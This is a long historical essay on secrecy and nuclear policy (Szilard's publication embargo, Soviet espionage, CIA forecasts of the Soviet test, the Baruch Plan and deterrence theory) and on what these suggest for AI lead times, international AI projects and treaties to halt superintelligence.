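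In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart uses letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. Fermi, then at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first appeal for secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, warning that fission might lead to bombs and promising a cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had just found the same thing. German troops had meanwhile occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and Szilard and Teller persuaded Fermi to ask the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers.

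On 31 March Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee, cabled a proposal to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, and Bohr went along despite his doubts.

Joliot-Curie replied that the idea was very reasonable but came too late, and then said he would publish. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history that the physicist Henry Smyth wrote in 1945, attributes this to a single American letter that had already gone to print. Weart found more reasons. The French had heard about secrecy only from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and a letter from Fermi two days after Szilard's had not mentioned it. If they kept quiet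 and others did not, they would lose credit for their discoveries and perhaps the money for work on nuclear power. They also expected private copies to reach Germany anyway.

Leo Szilard's scheme to withhold fission results from publication ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to join. On 22 April 1939 the team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany took it as a sign that chain reactions were a real possibility and wrote to their governments.

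Szilard continued alone. In 1940 he held back his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissile element, later named plutonium. But in June two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with bombs, published the first step of the process Turner had described. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist on a committee of the National Research Council, then asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee cleared the harmless papers and promised that the others would be published later with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled what American journals printed on fission, without government involvement. By then France was falling, and Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

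### What the silence cost the Germans, and what it told the Soviets

In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows the neutrons. This was the most valuable result that the Americans held back. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but he agreed when a senior colleague asked too.

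In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which contains a rare heavy form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure for graphite might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, rejects the story of Bothe's fatal mistake. The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle showed that Bothe's graphite had contained boron and cadmium, which absorb neutrons strongly, and reported this to Army Ordnance, the office in charge. Ordnance chose heavy water anyway because purifying graphite in bulk looked too expensive, a graphite reactor would need more uranium, and a plant in occupied Norway could supply heavy water. Around the end of 1941 it also decided against an industrial programme. Walker's account is stronger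 because he worked from the records of the German project. Fermi's figure might have led the Germans to look again at the price of pure graphite, but it would not have given them the factories. Turner's silence did not keep the idea of plutonium from them either, since Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had the same idea in Germany.

The censorship of fission research also gave Soviet scientists a clue. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to start work, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Stalin began a small programme that winter. The Wilson Center, which has published documents from the Soviet project, attributes the decision to intelligence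 reports as well as pressure from Soviet scientists, so Flerov's letter was probably one prompt among several.

### Secret from birth

After the war Congress wrote secrecy into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a category called restricted data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power, unless the Atomic Energy Commission released it. Unlike an ordinary military secret, which an official has to decide to classify, restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out at home, so lawyers call it "born secret". Anyone who passed it on intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The act also cut Britain off from this information, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Britain built its own bomb by 1952. A new act in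 1954 kept the category but gave private companies access to the information they needed to build power stations.

The main test of this law came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from encyclopaedia articles, factory tours and interviews. The Wisconsin magazine *The Progressive* planned to print his article, and the government went to court to stop it. Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article would teach anyone to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster, and he barred publication. In September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by a computer programmer, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November.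 As a result, no higher court has decided whether the born-secret rule is compatible with freedom of the press.

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most important fact, that an atomic bomb worked. Six days later the American government released Henry Smyth's history of the bomb project, which described fission, reactors, plutonium and the methods of enrichment but left out implosion. General Groves, who ran the project, approved the release partly to show staff what they could discuss publicly. A Soviet publisher soon printed tens of thousands of copies in translation.

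The scientists who founded the Federation of American Scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept", according to *A tale of openness and secrecy*. In the autumn of 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to prove something similar by figuring out how the bomb worked and writing it up for publication, but the War Department objected to publication.

The Federation's slogan was true of the physics but much less true of the engineering. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which advisers to the State Department wrote in 1946, lists skilled people and know-how "obtainable only in the actual practice of making atomic weapons" as parts of the American monopoly, along with factories, stockpiles and raw materials. Secrecy could protect dimensions, tolerances and chemical recipes for a time, because a rival would need months of experiments to rediscover them.

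### What the spies saved

Soviet intelligence sought this engineering detail. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed on a full description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, including the dimensions of its parts. Theodore Hall, a teenage American physicist, had independently told Soviet agents about implosion, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied sketches of the moulds for the explosives. Fuchs confessed in 1950 and went to prison. Hall's role became public only in the 1990s, and he was never charged.

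Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, ran the Soviet project from August 1945. He did not fully trust his scientists, so he used the stolen information to check their work, and he insisted that the first bomb copy the American one. Soviet designers had a lighter bomb of their own in mind, which they tested in 1951. It yielded 38 kilotons, nearly twice as much as the copy.

The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated in 1951 that espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least eighteen months. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that it saved the Soviets one to two years.

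A drawing of the bomb could save the Soviets only so much time, because they also needed uranium. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves had secured 97% of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo. Steury (2005) reports in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the best American ore was at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1–2%. Soviet search parties found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, later estimated that this alone had saved about a year. The first large Soviet reactor did not start until June 1948, and workers had extracted enough plutonium for one bomb by the middle of 1949.

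The Soviet Union tested its first bomb within weeks of producing the plutonium for it, so having the design early saved time only if the designers would otherwise have finished after the reactor crews. Fuchs's drawings may therefore have saved less time than is usually estimated. The spies probably helped more by reporting early on that graphite reactors and plutonium worked, which spared the Soviet Union from pursuing some of the parallel methods that Groves had funded.

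On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane over the North Pacific collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test. The test astonished many of Truman's advisers, and he announced it on 23 September.

### Scoring the forecasts

American officials had been trying to predict the date of the first Soviet test since before the war ended. The table lists the main forecasts, most of them taken from Gordin and Steury. The estimate by Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime research with him, comes from the Energy Department's history of the Manhattan Project on its OSTI website. Errors are measured from the actual test date, August 1949.

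| Date | Forecaster | Soviet bomb expected | Reasoning | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | Bush and Conant | Possible in 3–4 years (1947–48) | Any country with good scientists and industry could follow | 1–2 years too early |
| September 1945 | Groves | 7–10 years at peacetime effort (1952–55) | The industry would take longer than the science | 3–6 years too late |
| October 1945 | Szilard | Perhaps 6 years (1951) | Soviet physicists were capable | 2 years too late |
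| November 1945 | Groves | 15–20 years if in complete secrecy (1960–65) | Ruined economy, poor engineers | 11–16 years too late |
| October 1946 | CIA | 1950–53 | Soviet resources, set against American experience | Up to 4 years too late |
| December 1947 | CIA | Almost certainly not before 1951, doubtful before 1953 | Shortage of uranium | At least 1 year too late, probably over 3 |
| July 1948, repeated August 1949 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | Shortage of uranium | 1–4 years too late |

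The CIA last circulated its forecast of when the Soviets would have a bomb five days before their first test in 1949. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, recalls that Truman is supposed to have said the Soviets would "never" manage it. Robert Patterson of the War Department had told Truman in 1945 that the best experts expected a Soviet bomb in four to twenty years, according to a letter the State Department has published. The test fell within that range, but the range was too wide to plan with.

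People with more access to secrets generally made worse forecasts of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. Groves was more confident because he knew he controlled nearly all the known uranium, and he had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. Many of the physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them as able as the people at Los Alamos. But Gordin doubts that the physicists understood the problem better. Groves had correctly identified the obstacles that slowed the Soviet project most. He did not anticipate that Stalin could overcome them by taking factories from occupied countries and starving the civilian economy. The better forecasters were right to ignore obstacles that a ruthless enough government could remove, though few of them had reasoned that way.

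The CIA's mistake is more instructive because the agency had good evidence. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium to the Soviet Union each month, compared with American production of 3–5 tons a year. Such pure calcium had no plausible use except making uranium metal, and the CIA calculated that the shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of the metal a month. Its analysts inferred that the Soviets had two large plutonium reactors, but dismissed the idea because prewar geological surveys showed too little uranium in the Soviet Union. Those surveys were out of date, as the Soviets were already mining new deposits in the Urals.

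The same analysts, in a report of June 1947, assumed that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one Fermi first ran in December 1942. The Americans had gone from that reactor to a bomb in two years and seven months, so the analysts gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. But the first Soviet reactor had already started in Moscow on 25 December 1946. The same calculation from that date gives early August 1949, three weeks before the first Soviet test. The method was sound, but the analysts had the wrong starting date and treated the result as a worst case instead of a best guess.

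Gordin notes that forecasters who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. They rarely made clear whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile, so their agreement looked more solid than it was. He sees the same risk in forecasts of human-level AI, where companies hold private information and nobody has settled what is being forecast.

### How long a lead lasts in AI

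AI research began with open publication. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. In February 2019 OpenAI tried something like Szilard's plan on its own, withholding the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Two graduate students built a copy by August with about $50,000 worth of computing, and OpenAI released the original in November. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it didn't disclose the model's size or training method, citing competition as well as safety. DeepSeek and some other Chinese companies still publish many of their methods. One well-informed group that publishes can reveal much of what the others are withholding, as the French team did in 1939.

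Companies also reveal what is possible whenever they sell a product. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid most of the reasoning from users. About four months later DeepSeek published a model that matched o1 on several tests and explained how it was trained. DeepSeek may already have been pursuing this approach, but o1 showed every competitor that it worked.

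A more direct way to catch up is to steal the weights. The Soviets still needed plutonium to make use of Fuchs's drawings, whereas a model's weights are the finished product. In 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week they were on a public file-sharing network. A thief would not necessarily learn how to train the next model, though, and might fall behind again.

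A competitor can also imitate a model without breaking in. In distillation, developers train their own model on a better model's answers, which they can collect as ordinary customers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this.

Several groups have measured how far the followers are behind by comparing closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one index, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026, a gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

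The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

These figures may be too low. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by skill. AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*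 raises the possibility that distillation explains this. However, the leading closed developers are often closer to each other than to any open-weight model.

A lead of four to eight months, or perhaps twice that, limits what a leader can do alone. A company or government that uses its lead to pause and make its systems safe can stop for only about as long as it is ahead before followers reach the same point without having taken the same care. Four months may be enough to fix the software flaws that a new model can exploit, if the software's owners act quickly. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shrinking lag leaves them less time. Four months is not enough for research that might take years, such as how to control systems more capable than people.

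The main objection is that AI might speed up AI research. If progress doubled in pace, the same four-month lag would mean a gap in ability twice as large, and the leader might be able to do much more with it. This could make a short lead more valuable but not longer, because the followers would speed up in the same way four months later unless the leader had used the interval to stop them. Nuclear weapons had no such feedback, and the American lead over the Soviet Union stayed at around three to four years. The first full Soviet hydrogen bomb came in November 1955, three years after the American one.

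The leader would also have to know how far ahead it was. The United States had only one serious rival to watch and knew exactly what that rival had to build, but its intelligence service was still wrong by up to four years. An AI developer has several rivals, some of which may have better models than they have released. The leader would be safer planning for a lead at the short end of the estimates and seeking an agreement with the followers on anything that needs more time.

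## Why did the 1946 plan for international control fail?

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no nation could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons, and they asked the new United Nations to find a way to control them. The Soviet Union agreed in December. In January 1946 the General Assembly created a UN Atomic Energy Commission of twelve countries. There the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the world's uranium and its most dangerous nuclear plants under one international owner. The talks continued until 1949 and produced no agreement.

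### The consultants' argument

Secretary of State Byrnes asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position, and Acheson's committee appointed five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government electricity company. Oppenheimer taught the physics to the other four, three of whom were business executives. The consultants toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Their views differed widely at first, but they agreed on a plan within about seven weeks. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the plan and became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

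*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued against relying on countries to promise not to build bombs and on inspectors to check. Making reactor fuel requires the same mines, the same enrichment plants and many of the same reactors as making bombs. A legal civilian programme would therefore take a country most of the way to a weapon, and inspectors would have to work out what its government intended. The report cited an estimate that a single gaseous diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to watch the workers as well as the accounts. Good scientists would not want this job for long. Governments would also keep competing to build up their atomic industries, in case a rival was secretly preparing for war. The report concluded that this rivalry made inspection "unworkable as a sole means of control".

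The consultants proposed to remove the rivalry between governments by taking the dangerous work away from them. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the uranium and thorium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium in quantity. With a licence from the authority, countries could still use radioactive materials in medicine, run small research reactors and generate electricity with fuel it supplied. The consultants left these activities to countries because they feared that a total monopoly would disrupt so much of industry that no country would accept it.

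International ownership would also make inspection easier. National enrichment plants would be illegal, so an inspector who found one would not have to prove that someone was misusing it, and other countries would have a warning well before a bomb existed. The authority would do its own research, including on explosives, so that its staff would recognise new dangers. It would also spread its plants among countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would gain too much.

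The weakest part of the plan was its handling of fuel for national power stations. The consultants hoped to "denature" the fuel by mixing in another isotope that would make it useless for bombs. This works fairly well for uranium, which can be diluted with U-238, though a country with an enrichment plant can reverse it. It does not work for plutonium. The consultants admitted that denaturing could be undone and that the line between safe and dangerous activities would need constant review. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, critics soon attacked the report for relying on denaturing, including Groves, who had signed the letter recommending the report.

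In that letter, Acheson's committee also addressed American security. It estimated that explaining the plan to the United Nations might save a well-equipped country as much as one year of a five-year bomb programme. The rest of the information would follow in stages, with bomb design last. The United States would not have to stop making bombs when the authority opened, and the committee left the date for stopping to a later American decision.

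### Baruch and Gromyko

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. After Baruch wrote that the United States would disclose nothing without safeguards, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, recounts that Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. He brought in his own advisers, mostly from banking and business, and the consultants declined to stay on under him.

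Baruch kept the authority, its licences and the gradual transition, but he left more of the mining to private companies under the authority's supervision and wanted a survey of the world's uranium and thorium at the start. His main addition was punishment for violations, which the consultants had deliberately not discussed, according to *The Manhattan Project*. He listed the offences, such as possessing a bomb, and proposed that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape the penalty. He also changed the tone, telling the UN commission on 14 June 1946 that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead".

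Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, then discuss how to enforce the ban.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants | International authority, as owner | International authority, as owner or manager | National governments |
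| First step | Authority takes over raw materials | Survey of raw materials | Treaty banning the bomb |
| End of American bombs | Date left open | After the control system is working | Within three months of the treaty |
| Punishment | Not covered | Swift, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

In July Gromyko said the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The delegates then asked a committee of scientists whether control was technically possible. The scientists reported in October that they had found no technical reason to think it was impossible, though the Soviet member called their conclusions hypothetical because the Americans had supplied most of the information.

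On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union still had its veto in the Security Council, which sent the subject back to the commission. In June 1947 Gromyko proposed an international body that would periodically inspect nationally owned plants. The majority thought this too weak for the reasons the consultants had given. A second report passed in September over Soviet opposition, and in May 1948 the commission admitted it was deadlocked. The Soviet Union then vetoed a resolution to approve its reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, but the vote was not binding. The Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, two months after Truman announced the first Soviet test, and dissolved the commission in 1952.

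### Why the two sides did not agree

Baruch made the plan easier for the Soviet Union to refuse, but the Soviets also objected to a provision that came from the earlier Acheson-Lilienthal report, under which an international authority would own industry on Soviet territory. Dropping Baruch's veto clause would have left this objection in place. People who admire the report often blame Baruch. In *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from Los Alamos, Summerscales (2026) says that Soviet officials were cautiously interested in the report but rejected Baruch's version at once. Acheson, the journalist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace all thought the veto clause was worthless, since the only response to a country that broke the treaty would be war or nothing, whatever the voting rules were.

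The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle. In a letter to Truman in July 1946, Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which Moscow held just two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. The plan required Moscow to reveal both early on, while the United States kept its bombs, its factories and the option of walking away. *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs for most of the transition. Gromyko's version had the same fault in reverse, since the United States would have destroyed its weapons before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Smaller steps would not have solved this, because only the United States had bombs to dismantle.

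Evidence from Moscow suggests that Stalin would not have accepted even a fairer offer, though Wallace assumed he might have. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and the first Soviet reactor started five days before the December vote. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, describes Stalin's telegrams to his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946 Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a Soviet physicist advising the delegation, warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because the country seemed to oppose all inspection. On 7 November Molotov reported to Stalin that the Americans were making the same criticism, and he suggested adding international control to the Soviet proposals. Stalin agreed two days later.

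The timing suggests that Stalin and Molotov were responding to bad publicity rather than making a concession. The new inspectors would also have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway concludes that Stalin's close attention to the talks does not mean he wanted them to succeed. However, the telegrams do not record Stalin refusing a deal, since nobody offered him one he had to take seriously. The most direct statement comes from Gromyko, who said about forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. This is a recollection rather than a document from the time, but it fits what Stalin did.

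Gromyko was probably right about Truman as well. In July 1946 Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. The same month, the US Navy exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. Zaidi and Dafoe find that Truman had lost interest in international control by the middle of the year, and that Baruch's team preferred no agreement to a worse one because they expected the American lead to last for decades. Both governments came to use the talks mainly for propaganda. The consultants seem to have believed in their plan, but by the summer they had no say in it.

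Soviet fear of inspection may have mattered as much as Stalin's wish for a bomb. Inspectors would have learned where the Soviet plants were, and several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured attacking them before the Soviet Union had a weapon. American planners had great difficulty choosing targets because they knew so little about Soviet facilities, and an honest survey would have given them a list. Stalin also disliked foreigners moving around his country for reasons unrelated to the threat of attack. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have since described the general problem that monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side can reveal enough to endanger the other, and then no agreement on inspection suits both.

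### Could a different plan have passed?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, so they consider larger changes that might have, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945, or the United States and the Soviet Union being equally strong and so able to make equal concessions.

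The June 1947 proposals support their view. The Soviet Union offered at most inspection of plants that governments would continue to own, while the United States insisted on international ownership. An American government that accepted less would also have had to get the treaty through the Senate. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, even though 90% thought the secret could not be kept for long.

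It is harder to rule out that an earlier approach, such as the one Bohr proposed in 1944, could have worked. Stalin's programme was small then, and he had not yet seen what the weapon could do at Hiroshima. He already knew about the American project from his spies, so telling him would have given away little. But after a friendlier start, the two sides would still have had to settle who would disarm first and who would allow inspectors in. By 1946 it's very unlikely that any version of the plan could have satisfied both Stalin and the Senate. The IAEA, the weaker successor to the proposed authority, inspects plants but does not own them.

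### Zaidi and Dafoe's lessons

Zaidi and Dafoe, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, drew nine main lessons from the episode. They found that radical proposals can become official policy in a crisis, but that support for them can vanish quickly. They also listed ways the case differs from AI. Because it is a single case, they advised readers to learn more from how people behaved than from the outcome.

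Zaidi and Dafoe draw the lesson that support from "realists", people who put national power first, may be crucial. Events within the United States support this. Byrnes had left sceptical members of Congress out of his first attempt at atomic diplomacy in 1945, and they undermined it. Baruch's appointment won Congress over, but he gained its backing by promising that the United States would give up nothing important until the end, the condition the Soviet Union found least acceptable. Winning over realists can therefore lose a plan its foreign partner, which the lesson does not make clear.

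They also say that technical experts can do a lot to shape proposals and should have a central role. Oppenheimer's part in the 1946 report shows how much influence an expert can have when nobody else in the group understands the subject. It also shows the danger, because the others couldn't judge whether his hopes for denaturing were realistic. The experts had shaped the report, but they had little influence over policy once Truman gave the job to Baruch.

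Groves's secret figures on uranium supplies made officials too confident that the American monopoly would last, which weakened the case for a deal. Better information might have made them more willing to compromise. But Zaidi and Dafoe's own account of preventive war suggests that it might also have made an attack on the Soviet plants more likely, which qualifies their warning about secrecy.

### One international project for AI

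Some people want a version of the 1946 plan's authority for AI. In 2023, Altman and two colleagues called for something like the IAEA and, in the same statement, suggested that major governments could set up a single project and fold existing efforts into it. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further that year in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from doing so. Companies could still develop narrower systems, much as countries under the 1946 plan could still use radioactive materials in medicine. The three acknowledge that they do not address whether governments would agree.

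A project like this would face the same dispute over the order of steps. The leading country would want proof that its rivals had no hidden programme before handing over its best models, and the rivals would want a share of the models before opening their data centres. The consultants' protection against a collapse would also be less useful. They could spread plants around the world because a country that seized one would still have to make a bomb. A country that seized the consortium's computers might get the finished weights and could run them the same day.

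Who controls the project is another old difficulty. Skobeltsyn predicted in 1946 that any international atomic organisation would probably be American. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, draws on the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Votes depended on investment, so the United States began with a majority, which made it easier for Washington to join. The Soviet Union stayed out and later founded a rival network, Intersputnik. A rival was tolerable for satellites, but a ban on all advanced AI outside the project would not work if China built its own.

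### Treaties to stop superintelligence

Others want governments to forbid the most advanced systems instead of building them together. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement.

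The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if developers build it with present methods, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth of the largest runs so far, and monitor runs above 10²². They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using today's models.

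Chips take the place of uranium in this design. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost roughly half a million dollars, would have to keep the chips in a registered and monitored facility. An unregistered cluster would be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove bad intent. The consultants used the same argument for banning national enrichment plants, and it is the most useful idea the draft takes from 1946.

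Joint leadership by the United States and China would address Skobeltsyn's complaint, and a freeze would not require one side to disarm first. But a freeze would also preserve whatever lead the United States had when it began. The Soviet Union refused to accept a freeze that would have left it without a bomb. China would be giving up less, because it already has AI models and its best are months behind American ones. It might, however, see the American advantage in chips as permanent.

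Governments would again fear inspection, though less strongly. Large data centres are already visible from the air, so a register of them would reveal fewer targets than a survey of Soviet plants would have in 1946. Inspectors who check what the chips are doing could still learn commercial and military secrets. Governments would also find it as hard to agree on punishment as they did over Baruch's plan. Two of the institute's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that governments should be prepared to bomb an illegal data centre if nothing else works.

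The computing limit also resembles denaturing, because the whole treaty depends on a technical line between safe and dangerous work. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, so a limit that is safe one year may be too high the next. The draft acknowledges that such advances could weaken the limit, which is partly why it would restrict research as well. The consultants of 1946 wanted their authority to do the most advanced research itself so that it would know where the line should be, whereas inspectors under a halt treaty would have to judge dangerous systems without building any.

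The institute's researchers think their treaty would work technically if governments adopted it now, but they acknowledge that governments lack the political will. The UN's scientists reached a similar conclusion about the technical side of atomic control in October 1946, but it did not bring the two governments closer to agreement.

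## Did nuclear deterrence keep the peace, and could it work for AI?

When talks on international control of nuclear weapons ended without agreement in 1949, the United States and the Soviet Union both had the bomb. They came to rely on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by credibly threatening unacceptable retaliation. Some writers on AI now expect the United States and China to restrain each other in a similar way, by threatening to sabotage any attempt to gain world dominance through AI.

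### The theorists

Bernard Brodie, a Yale professor who studied naval warfare, turned to nuclear strategy within days of Hiroshima. Air defences could once wear an attacker down by destroying some of the bombers on each raid, but now a single aircraft could destroy a city. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, concluded that armed forces had existed to win wars and must now exist to avert them. He thought the bomb favoured aggressors unless they expected retaliation in kind, so the United States first had to ensure it could always retaliate. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy, reprints his warning that the bomb might deter direct attacks on great powers without preventing the political crises that lead to war.

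Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that owning the bomb was not enough to deter an attack, though many people at the time assumed it was. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the US Air Force had helped to found, he had found that a surprise attack could destroy most of the American bombers at overseas bases before they took off. To retaliate, he wrote, a force must survive the attack, receive its orders, reach the enemy with enough fuel, get past the air defences and destroy targets that the enemy has had time to protect. A country should therefore count the weapons it would have left after an attack. The ability to retaliate with them is called second-strike capability.

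In RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and his colleagues suggested remedies that included spreading the air force's bombers over more airfields, keeping some in the air and adding protected missiles faster. They also wanted coded locks on the weapons, because spreading the weapons out made an unauthorised launch more likely. The air force kept armed bombers in the air for much of the 1960s, and stopped after two crashes scattered plutonium in Spain and Greenland.

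Thomas Schelling, an economist who also worked at RAND, studied what happens when both sides are vulnerable. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) imagines a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may fear that the homeowner is about to shoot, so he has a reason to shoot first. The homeowner has the same reason, and each knows this about the other. A small chance of an attack can grow in this way until two rational people shoot each other. This mutual fear is much weaker if neither can win by shooting first.

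Schelling also asked why anyone would believe a threat that would ruin the person who carried it out. If Soviet troops had taken West Berlin, an American nuclear attack would have brought retaliation on American cities. One answer was commitment, or giving up the freedom to back down. The American garrison in Berlin was too small to stop the Soviet army, but its soldiers' deaths would have made it hard for a president to stay out. Daniel Ellsberg, another RAND analyst, explained in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) that a threatener can also stake something he would lose by backing down, or seem irrational.

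Schelling's other answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". History News Network illustrates it with two people chained together at the edge of a cliff, where the first to give in loses a prize. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can start dancing near the edge, and the other may give in because he is less willing to risk a fall. On this view, a nuclear crisis is a contest over who will accept more risk of a war that neither side wants.

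Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, argued in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that deterrence might fail, so a country should prepare to fight and survive a nuclear war. He estimated that the American economy would recover within a year if two million people died and within a century if 160 million did, and he thought shelters could make the difference between those two death tolls. He also wanted the United States to be able to threaten a first strike if the Soviet Union invaded Europe, which nobody would believe unless the country could survive Soviet retaliation. But shelters and a first-strike force look like preparations for an attack, which adds to the fear that Schelling described.

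### What survives a first strike

Suppose that a country has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, as the United States did by the late 1960s. An attacker aims two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, so the number of missiles left is

1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 40.

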